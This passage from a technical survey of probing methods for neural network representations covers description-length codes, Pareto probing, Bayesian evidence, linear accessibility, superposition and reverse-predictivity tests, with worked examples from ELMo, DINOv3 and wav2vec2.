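Suppose that probes trained on all 1,600 labels reach the same training loss on A and B, 0.35 bits per label. The probes' final scores could then be identical, but A's code is much shorter because its probe learned sooner.

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, give a real example using images of three overlaid handwritten digits, one red, one green and one blue, where the label is always the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, a network that saw only the red digit did about as well on held-out data as networks that also saw the others. But its description length was about 430 bits shorter, because the other networks needed roughly the first 2,000 examples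 to learn to ignore the green and blue digits.

### How much of the message is the probe?

If Bob already had the final probe in the example above, sending the labels would take 1,600 × 0.35 = 560 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the online code as the bits needed to describe the probe, which gives 220 bits for A and 690 for B. This interpretation was a heuristic until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proved that the remainder is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels almost perfectly, which the probes for A and B don't do.

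Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on new examples instead of its training loss. The difference is large if the labels are coin tosses. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can memorise all 1,600 of them, so its training loss is close to zero, and Voita and Titov's subtraction counts nearly the whole message as a description of the probe. On new examples, the loss is still about 1 bit per label, so the excess description length is about zero. Excess description length therefore counts only what the probe learned that carries over to other data, while Voita and Titov's measure also includes what it memorised.

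Neither part of the code is a good measure of ease alone. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) split the online code into its two parts for RoBERTa models trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words, and for untrained ones. The probe generally took the fewest bits to encode for the untrained models. A probe that learns almost nothing takes few bits to encode, but the labels still take many bits to encode with its help.

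### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. They used 950,028 training labels and an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 consists of word vectors that don't depend on context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real (kbits) | Online code, random (kbits) | Variational code, real (kbits) | Variational code, random (kbits) |
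|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the two accuracies are less than 6 points apart, but the online code for the random tags is more than five times as long. At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags because only the real tags can depend on the sentence, and a word vector doesn't reflect the sentence. But the probe has to learn each word's random tag separately, so Alice needs extra bits to send the tag when the word first appears. Real tags follow patterns that apply to many words, so the probe can soon predict the tags of words it hasn't seen.

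It would be fairer to say that accuracy and description length measure different things than to say, as Voita and Titov do, that only description length is correct here. Accuracy depends on how much ambiguity remains after training, while description length also depends on how many separate facts the probe had to learn. The design of the control task also guarantees part of the gap. If a text has 40,000 distinct words and each random tag carries 4 bits of information, no code can average less than 160 kbits, however good the representation is.

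The variational code also produces smaller probes for the real tags than for the random ones. At layer 1, training reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Even the random tags are highly compressible, since a uniform code would need about 5,100 kbits. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which applies the online code to a time series model, says a selective probe should fail to compress a control task at all. This expectation is reasonable for shuffled labels, but not for tags that a probe can memorise and reuse.

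### How stable the code lengths are

Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight settings and for the real tags in two. The code, however, was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The code length for the real tags also varied little across settings, from 163 to 173 kbits at layer 0, 87 to 96 at layer 1, and 107 to 116 at layer 2.

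The code length for the random tags was much less stable. At layer 0, it ranged from 275 to 438 kbits and was longest for the smallest probes. A small probe can't memorise many tags, so Alice has to keep sending extra bits to encode the tags of words that have already appeared. Description length therefore doesn't simply penalise large probes.

Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2. They scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter code length than layer 2 with all five seeds. Conditional probing also ranked layer 1 above layer 2, whereas selectivity had favoured layer 2.

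Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random weights above them. For part-of-speech tagging on a larger dataset, the online code at layer 1 was 192 kbits for the trained model and 294 for the random one, with accuracies of 97.8% and 95.7%. They conclude from compression ratios (the uniform code's length divided by the probe's) that the random model gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. Measured in kbits, the random model's gain is 62% of the trained model's, because layer 0 needed 462 kbits, so the random layer saved 168 and the trained layer 270. Ratios also need care because *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) inverts the definition, so that lower is better.

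### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A description length combines accuracy and effort in a single number, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) keep the two separate and argue that neither is a sensible goal alone. If we look only for the most accurate probe, we learn about the sentence rather than the representation, for the reasons given in the mutual information argument. If we insist on a very simple probe, a one-hot vector often does best, because it directly provides the word's identity, which is the most useful clue.

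One way to measure how easily a property can be extracted is to train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises the trade-off. For example, suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and three probes with complexities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 have accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90%. The area is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.68. A fourth probe with complexity 0.5 and accuracy 75% would not change the area, because the second probe is simpler and more accurate.

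For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank of the weight matrix or by its nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it roughly reflects both the rank and the size of the weights. For MLPs, they train the probe on shuffled labels and measure its accuracy on the training data. This accuracy shows how much the probe can memorise, unlike held-out accuracy on shuffled labels.

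The choice among these measures matters. These are the hypervolumes for part-of-speech labelling in Finnish, where the random representation gives each word a fixed random vector:

| Complexity measure | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Rank | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Memorising shuffled labels | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

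FastText does better than BERT when measured by the nuclear norm, worse when measured by rank, and equally well when measured by memorisation. The order of one-hot and random vectors also depends on the measure, even though both identify the word and carry no other information.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute much of the problem to easy tasks. Assigning each word its most common tag in the training data was 72–87% accurate across five languages. They recommend predicting the full dependency tree instead. On that task, with complexity measured by memorisation, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly lower in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27).

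### Averaging over every probe the prior allows

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, score a representation by its Bayesian evidence. This is the probability of the correct labels before the probe has learned anything from them, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

p(y | R, P) = ∫ p(y | R, θ) p(θ | P) dθ

R is the representation, and P specifies the probe's architecture and the prior over its weights θ. A probe gives the correct labels a low probability if it is too simple to produce them, or if it is so flexible that it spreads probability over many other labellings.

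In the earlier example of the four corners of a square, a linear probe can produce 14 of the 16 labellings and a suitable MLP can produce all 16. We assume that each gives equal probability to every labelling it can produce. If the real labels are linearly separable, the evidence is 1/14 for the linear probe and 1/16 for the MLP, which favours the linear probe. If only diagonally opposite corners share a label, the evidence is 0 for the linear probe and still 1/16 for the MLP, which favours the MLP.

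The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is a description length in bits. It is exactly the length of an online code that sends one label at a time and updates the probe by Bayes' rule. The variational code can't be shorter, because it exceeds this length by the KL divergence between β and the exact posterior over the weights given the labels.

For each representation, Immer and colleagues choose the probe with the highest evidence. The options are linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, with varying weight decay. In 28 tasks, random representations never beat pretrained ones. The random representations were easy to beat because every example got a new random vector, so the vectors didn't even identify the word. An untrained network would have been a harder test.

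For tasks on single words and pairs of words, the best probe for an informative representation was usually an MLP. FastText was better than BERT at predicting tense, and in Turkish it did best on all the single-word tasks. BERT was better at predicting dependency labels in all six languages. The language model T5 did best on the four whole-sentence tasks, but on two of them no representation had much higher evidence than random vectors. The best probe for those two tasks was linear, perhaps because it mostly predicted the most common label regardless of the representation.

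### Easy for which reader?

All these scores depend on assumptions about the probe. Immer and colleagues' method requires a set of priors, though they count it as an advantage that, unlike Pareto probing, it doesn't require a measure of complexity. If that set included a prior concentrated on weights that already solve the task, the evidence would be close to its maximum and would not measure how hard those weights were to find. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues make the same objection to description length, since someone can always choose a prior that favours a particular probe.

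The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but its length depends on how Alice and Bob train. Bornschein and colleagues found that continual training, with earlier examples mixed in, usually gave shorter codes than retraining from scratch for each block with the same amount of compute. Donoway and colleagues note that randomly shuffling the examples adds variance to the code length without changing its expected value, and they recommend using the same order, or averaging over several, when comparing experiments.

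The number of labels is a more serious problem, because it can change which representation scores best. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) ran the part-of-speech task on ELMo with different amounts of labeled data. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 labels, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's.

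They explain this with an artificial example. One representation is the correct label, flipped at random in, say, 10% of cases. The other is a string of d random bits, and the label indicates whether a certain hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. A probe can learn to use the noisy label almost at once, but it always needs an average of 0.47 bits to encode each correct label. With the string, an algorithm that solves a system of equations can find the hidden subset after about d labels and then predict perfectly. If it needs 1 bit per label until then, the string gives the shorter total code once there are more than about 2.1d labels. A linear probe could never learn to predict the label from the string, as in the earlier XOR example.

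Whitney and colleagues therefore fix a target loss ε instead of the number of labels. If L(n) is the expected loss after training on n labels, their two measures are

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over all n

To reach a target of ε = 0.1, ELMo's layer 1 needed about 238,000 labels and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 didn't reach it with the data available. When there isn't enough data, these measures give only a lower bound, which is better than a premature ranking. The ranking can still depend on the target, because the loss curves of two representations may cross, in which case a lenient target can favour one and a strict target the other.

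The best type of probe can also change as labels accumulate. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, use an online code that switches between linear probes and MLPs with up to seven hidden layers, depending on how well each has been predicting. They tested it on image networks with 19 datasets. The code mostly favoured linear probes or MLPs with one hidden layer for ordinary photographs, but deeper MLPs for properties such as an object's distance or orientation. The ranking of six networks also depended on the probe. A ResNet-50 trained on labelled images came third with linear probes, fifth with MLPs and last with the switching code, but its average ranks, between 3.8 and 4.5, did not differ significantly from those of the networks ranked nearest to it.

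### Do the measures agree?

The measures mostly agree when the differences are large. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues found that ordinary probe scores and online codes followed similar curves as the amount of pretraining text grew, with most of the improvement coming before 100 million words. Pareto probing and Bayesian evidence both rank fastText above BERT for Turkish parts of speech and BERT above fastText for English dependency labels.

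The variational and online codes disagree more when representations are close. Voita and Titov tested seven tasks on the trained ELMo. In two of them, labelling entities and classifying relations, the variational code was shortest at layer 1 and the online code at layer 2, but the two layers never differed by more than 3 kbits. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 kbits) than for the trained one (56.8), although the trained model was more accurate and had the shorter online code.

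A claim that one representation makes a property easier to extract is convincing if it holds across several codes, several kinds of probe, and the range of label counts that matters in practice. A lead of a few per cent on a single measure may disappear with a different prior or more labels.

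## Linearity as a criterion of success

The most common standard for easy extraction is that a linear probe succeeds. Many researchers also take this success as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store properties as directions in the space of activations. Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

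Researchers distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them linearly. A feature here is any property of the input that a network might store. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

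### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. Suppose a text has m features with values z₁ to z_m. Under linear representation, the activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per feature:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Under linear accessibility, each feature i also has a probe vector b_i that recovers its value to within a small error ε, for every input under consideration:

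|b_i · h − z_i| < ε

A linear probe tests the second claim. Its cross-entropy, for instance, measures the usable information that linear predictors can extract.

Even when both claims hold, the probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the network stores the feature. Suppose a text about a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (1, 1), so a text about a happy cat gives (2, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) reads the cat feature perfectly, because its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and its dot product with (1, 1) is 0, but it points 45 degrees away from (1, 0). Garg and colleagues show that each feature's probe vector mainly needs to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that store the other features.

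### Why networks might use linear codes

One explanation for linear codes is that the next layer can use them easily. Layers usually start by taking weighted sums of the activation, so a unit can respond directly to any feature that a weighted sum recovers. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in 2022.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, develop this idea into a theorem about transformers. They assume that each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and that the same weights apply at every token position. They also assume that two parts of the model read the residual stream linearly. One is the part of each attention head that copies information between tokens. The other is the final layer, which scores every possible next token by a weighted sum. Models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA fit this description, except that they rescale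 the residual stream before each readout.

The theorem covers "communicable" features. A feature is communicable if it occurs in more than one context and a linear readout can recover its value, meaning that for some vector w, the product w·h with the activation h depends only on the feature. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, since any other difference would change w·h. The readout therefore uses only the component of the activation along w in every context.

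The proof seems right, but its definition of "communicable" already requires linear readability, so the theorem can't explain why a feature is linearly readable in the first place. Another argument by Saurez and colleagues comes closer to explaining this. A model's vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has components, so the tokens can't all have perpendicular directions. If tokens share attributes, and only a few attributes matter in any one context, the best arrangement builds each token's vector from a smaller set of shared feature directions, which the final layer then reads linearly. This argument depends on training finding the best arrangement. It also explains little about the middle of the network, where an MLP layer can pass several weighted sums through nonlinear units and so use features that no single weighted sum recovers.

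One experiment tested the role of the output layer by training a small transformer on division modulo 97 (clock arithmetic with 97 hours) with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. In one run, the MLP head reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded in exactly those runs. Gradient descent evidently doesn't guarantee a linear code when the output layer doesn't require one. The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary transformers, though, because any model that answers correctly through a linear output layer has, by definition, a linearly readable answer at that layer.

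Their other evidence is that different descriptions of a thing share a direction. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared each attention head's output for a word such as "France" with its average output for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86% to 98% of heads, depending on the dataset, the output for the word was more similar to the average for descriptions of its own class than to the averages for other classes.

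Lee and colleagues point out that the theoretical results they survey apply to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. The training data may also matter. They describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who found linear codes for relations between words that often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive.

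### Curved codes

The sign rule from earlier, in which a sentence is true exactly when two components have the same sign, is the simplest example of information that a linear probe can't read. The failed run on modular division is a less artificial example. Curved codes cause a milder version of the problem, because whether a linear probe succeeds depends on how the researcher writes the labels.

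According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and others found in 2025 that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Each point's position determines the day exactly. But if the points are evenly spaced and the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the best linear probe for the number has an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle while their numbers are the furthest apart. A linear probe that treats the days as seven categories gets every one right, since a straight line can separate any one point from the other six. A linear probe for the sine and cosine of the angle would also be perfect.

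Concentric codes are harder for a linear probe to read. If one label lies on an inner ring and another on a surrounding outer ring, no straight line separates them, so the probe fails even when the labels are categories. A probe that received the activation's squared length would succeed. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that a GRU, a type of recurrent network, used a concentric code to store the positions of tokens in a sequence.

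Lee and colleagues also list spiral codes, such as the one GPT-J and two other models use for numbers in two-digit addition. If a spiral rises steadily along its axis, a linear probe could still read the number from the height. The term "nonlinear code" therefore covers some cases in which a linear probe fails completely and others in which it loses little accuracy.

### Superposition

Language involves many more features than an activation has dimensions. In superposition, a model stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap, which can work because only a few features are active at any one time. A linear probe can then fail to read the features even when the activation is an exact weighted sum of them.

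Take three features with values between 0 and 1, stored in a plane along directions 120° apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

As long as at most two features are active, h determines all three values. But no linear probe can correctly read whether z₁ is above 0.5 for every such activation. If features 1 and 2 both have the value 0.6, the activation is (0.3, 0.52) and the answer is yes. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 0.6, the activation is (0.3, −0.52) and the answer is also yes. The midpoint between them is (0.3, 0), where only feature 1 is active, with the value 0.3, so the answer is no. A linear probe that labels both outer points "yes" must also label the midpoint "yes", so it cannot get all three right.

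*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting like this one to show how a probe can be perfect on its training data but fail when features combine in a new way. Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3. In the plane above, a linear probe with weights (1, 0.58) then computes z₁ − z₃ and separates the training examples perfectly. Subtracting z₃ makes no difference in training, because feature 3 is always absent when feature 1 is present. When the two occur together, the probe misses many cases. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

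The larger simulations had up to 10,000 features. The main alternative to a linear probe was sparse coding, which takes each activation and searches for a small set of features that add up to it. When sparse coding was given the true feature directions, it was about 97% accurate on new combinations at every size. When it had to learn the directions, it still beat the linear probe with up to 500 features (92% against 83%), but it fell behind at larger sizes because it learned the directions badly.

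A linear probe can need many more dimensions than a nonlinear decoder to recover the same features. If at most k of m features are active, classical results show that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a nonlinear decoder. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that k² log m are enough. They extend the lower bound to linear classifiers of yes-or-no features. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical activation with 4,096 components falls between the two. Both estimates are rough because they leave out the constants in the formulas.

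The k² comes from interference. When a probe reads feature i, it gets

b_i · h = z_i + Σ (over j ≠ i) z_j (b_i · a_j)

In the worst case, all k active features push the reading the same way, so each overlap has to be smaller than ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so d has to grow with k².

Linear probes need far fewer dimensions for typical inputs than for the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that when the feature directions are random, the positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough for any given set of k active features out of m, with high probability. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features of strength 1, the interference in one reading has a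 standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is then 3.2 standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so the probe errs about 0.07% of the time. That error rate is negligible when testing for one common property, but a researcher trying to list every active feature out of a million would get about 700 false positives along with the 100 features that are active.

Real features don't have random directions. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This similarity helps a probe on ordinary text but hurts it on phrases like "Christmas in July", where one feature occurs without the other.

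It is still unclear how much superposition harms linear probes on real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared logistic probes on raw activations with probes on sparse codes in eight text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 95.62% for raw activations and 95.79% for sparse codes on Gemma-2-2B, and 92.21% and 92.38% on Pythia-70M. But the test texts resembled the training texts, and the researchers' theory predicts failure on unseen combinations of familiar concepts. They know of no public benchmark that holds out such combinations.

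### A grid that linear probes could not read

A linear probe can also fail because of how the researcher poses the question. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to steer an agent around walls to a goal on a grid, and tested whether the model's activations held a map. Their probe took an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or was padding outside a smaller grid. On 11 × 11 grids, an MLP probe was 75.7% accurate and a linear probe 39.1%, which they took to suggest that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

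In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of probe on activations from the reasoning the model writes before each move. They also added a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Guessing among the four real cell types gives a balanced accuracy of 0.25. Across both models and several ways of choosing tokens, linear probes scored between 0.23 and 0.30 and MLP probes between 0.34 and 0.47. Linear probes for the next move did much better, scoring 0.80 in GPT-OSS-20B with the best choice of tokens.

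Dimofte and colleagues call the grid result inconclusive because a linear probe can't read the activation differently for different cells. Its score for "goal" is w·h plus a term that depends on the coordinates, so the activation raises or lowers the score by the same amount for every cell on the grid.

A corridor with two cells shows how serious this is. Suppose one component of the activation is −1 when the goal is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, and the queried cell's coordinate is coded the same way. The cell contains the goal exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. This is the sign rule again, and a linear probe fails on it even though the activation encodes the goal's position linearly in a single component, because appending the coordinates makes the task nonlinear.

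So the gap between 39.1% and 75.7% isn't good evidence that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell. The MLP's low scores in the later study suggest another problem, which Dimofte and colleagues also raise. The model can look back at the grid in its prompt, so it has little need to encode the whole layout at every token. Dimofte and colleagues propose testing only whether a probe can tell if the cells next to the agent are walls.

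### Why enough random features will do

The opposite error is to infer too much from a linear probe's success. We have seen probes do surprisingly well on untrained networks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, build on a 2007 result by Rahimi and Recht, which explains why this should happen whenever a network is wide enough.

Each component of an untrained network's activation is a random function of the input, which we can picture as a wave across the space of inputs with a random direction and wavelength. A single wave is unrelated to the property being probed, but a weighted sum of many waves can approximate almost any smooth function, as a mixture of pure tones can approximate almost any sound. A linear probe computes such a sum, so with enough waves, some choice of weights will track the property closely.

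The proof works like an opinion poll. It starts from the fact that a sufficiently smooth property is equal to an average over all possible random features, each with its own weight. A real network has only a sample of d features. The average over the sample differs from the true average, but the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. To read k properties with a mean squared error of at most ε, it is enough to have

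d = kK²R² / (εδ)

where δ is the chance of an unlucky draw, K limits the size of the features, and R measures how complicated the properties are. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of features. A property that jumps about from one input to the next has a very large R, or falls outside the theorem altogether, so "almost any smooth target" doesn't mean any labelling whatever.

The theorem also guarantees only that good weights exist. The probe has to learn them from labelled examples, and it may need many more examples with a random representation than with a trained one.

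### What a linear world model requires

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast two kinds of network in which a linear probe would succeed. In one, the properties make up most of the representation. In the other, the representation is a rich collection of nonlinear features, and the properties happen to be readable from it. They call the first a linear world model and define it as

h = Wz̃ + μ + e

Here z̃ holds the values of the properties, rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1. W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant vector, and e is a remainder that is uncorrelated with z̃. The mean squared length of e is at most σ² times the variance of Wz̃. If σ² is 0, the activation is an exact linear function of the properties.

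They propose three tests. Reverse predictivity runs the probe backwards, using linear regression to predict the activation from the property values z:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖h − W_rev z − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

The reverse R² is the share of the representation's variance that the properties can predict. A linear world model has a reverse R² of at least 1/(1 + σ²). If ten properties each occupy a different one of 1,000 independent components with equal variance, an ordinary probe has a forward R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 0.01.

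Reverse R² has a ceiling. Predictions made from r independent numbers can vary in at most r directions, so they can't explain more variance than the r directions in which the activations vary most (the leading principal components). If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Dividing the reverse R² by C_r makes it easier to compare networks whose variance has a different spread.

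The second test, spectral concentration, measures whether the leading directions encode the properties. It keeps the first r principal components, rescales each to variance 1, and reports the average share of their variance that the properties predict linearly. The last test, transfer, checks whether a probe trained under one condition, such as one drawing style, works under another.

A linear world model is a much stricter condition than linear representation in Garg and colleagues' sense. Imagine an activation that is the sum of a thousand independent, equally strong features in perpendicular directions. Its code is perfectly linear, yet any twelve of the features account for only 1.2% of the variance. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for this, because the ceiling is also 1.2%. But if the other features were stronger than the twelve, the normalised score would fall too, even though the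 code would still be perfectly linear. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether the rest of the representation is nonlinear or just encodes other things.

### The same forward score from different representations

Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests on simulated inputs, where they knew the answer. Each input had two properties, the coordinates of a point in a square. They turned each point into 256 random waves and fed these to a small network. They left one version of the network untrained and trained the others to report the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

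At a width of 1,024, the forward R² was 1.000 both with and without weight decay, while the reverse R² was 0.99 with it and 0.78 without. The untrained network's forward R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100, but its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. Weight decay probably raised the reverse R² because reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, and penalizing those weights pushes the network to give the property more variance.

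Spectral concentration was less decisive here. It was close to 1 for both trained networks, so it did not show the effect of weight decay. In untrained networks, it rose with width, from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024.

### DINOv3 and twelve positions

The main experiment used DINOv3-B/16, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one with sea animals and one with horses. Every scene has four people and two animals, and the probes had to predict their 12 position coordinates. The last two rows of the table use the average of the vectors for all parts of the image, and the other rows use the model's single summary vector.

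| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of the ceiling (sea style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

By the usual standard, a forward R² of 0.88 would count as strong evidence that DINOv3 represents positions linearly. But the reverse R² of 0.18 means that the positions predict only 18% of the variance in the representation. DINOv3 is therefore far from a linear world model of these positions, although its reverse R² is about ten times that of its untrained copy.

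The untrained forward score depends heavily on how the researchers fitted the probe. At first they used the same penalty on large weights for both networks. The untrained network's activations have 14 to 29 times less total variance, so a probe needs larger weights to read them and the penalty lowers its score much more. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained score rose from 0.33 to 0.66 and the apparent benefit of training shrank from 0.55 to 0.25, while reverse R² hardly changed. A badly tuned probe on the untrained baseline can make training look much more beneficial than it is.

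The transfer results are harder to judge. Kutluozen and colleagues regard them as the strongest sign of learned structure, because the trained network's lead over the untrained one is about the same in the new style (0.42) as in the old one (0.41). But the correlation for the trained network's probe drops from 0.91 to 0.65. With the summary vector, the transferred probe had an R² of 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, even after its predictions were rescaled to suit the new style. So part of what the probe reads is common to both styles, but much of it is specific to one. In another image model, CLIP, the trained network transferred barely better than the untrained one (0.34 against 0.31).

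Five other image transformers showed similar gaps in reverse R². Counting DINOv3-B/16, the gaps ranged from 0.145 to 0.235. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models have higher forward scores and lower reverse scores. On photographs of celebrities' faces labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, trained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, and untrained models reached 7% to 11%.

Simpler pictures can reverse the result. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of single objects in plain rooms, trained and untrained DINOv3 both have a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² is 0.11 for the trained network, 0.67 for the untrained one and 0.84 for the raw pixels. A few colours and sizes account for most of the variation between such images, so a network that just passes its input along gets a high score. The comparison also depends on how the researchers code the properties. Trained DINOv3 scored 0.56 below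 the untrained copy on 3D Shapes when they coded cyclic properties as points on a circle and left out categories, but 0.08 above it when they coded every property as an ordinary number.

Kutluozen and colleagues caution that a low score rules out only a linear world model of the chosen properties. Properties that lie along a curve score low even if the network encodes them faithfully, as do properties stored in superposition or along directions with little variance. A high score doesn't establish a linear world model either. They also doubt that we should expect a general-purpose model to be one, since it benefits from representing many things besides the properties a researcher has listed. Their experiments cover only vision models. They argue that the same tests apply to language models once someone has specified the properties, which is much easier for a drawing program than for ordinary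 text.

### Predicting activations from features

*Beyond Decodability* probes models of text and speech in the reverse direction. Its encoding probe predicts activations from many kinds of features at once, using a regression that penalizes large weights. The score is the unexplained variance, 1 minus R². To measure how much one kind of feature contributes, the researchers remove it, refit the regression and see how much the unexplained variance rises.

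An encoding probe measures different features on the same scale, so we can compare how much each matters to a representation. Ordinary probes of the speech model wav2vec2 identify the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these accuracies don't show which matters more, because the tasks differ in difficulty. In an encoding probe of the same model, removing the speech sounds raises the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker does.

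The two directions differ most clearly in a version of wav2vec2 that the researchers trained further to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe can still read speech sounds from its top layers well above the majority baseline. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe makes almost no difference, whereas removing speaker identity leaves nearly all the variance unexplained. A version trained for speech recognition shows the reverse pattern. Ordinary probes can still identify speakers above the baseline from its top layers, although speaker identity contributes very little to the encoding probe.

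Encoding probes also help separate the contributions of correlated features. In a made-up example, all the features together leave 60% of the variance unexplained. Without grammatical features the figure is 62%, without word meanings it is 70%, and without either it is 80%. Of the 20 points lost by removing both, only grammar explains 2, only word meanings explain 10, and either could explain the other 8. An ordinary probe for grammar could succeed by using only that shared variance.

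In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing word meanings raised the unexplained variance more than removing grammar did, but removing grammar always raised it too. The effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models. *Beyond Decodability* concludes that word meanings can't fully account for the success of grammar probes.

The ranking of word meanings above grammar is less secure than the finding that both contribute, because a larger or richer set of features can explain more variance for that reason alone. Grammar's contribution is also uncertain. The grammatical features include each word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, and BERT adds a vector for each token's position to its input, so some of the variance the regression attributes to grammar in BERT could come from position. Removing the position and length features separately would show how much.

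## The size of the model and the number of labels

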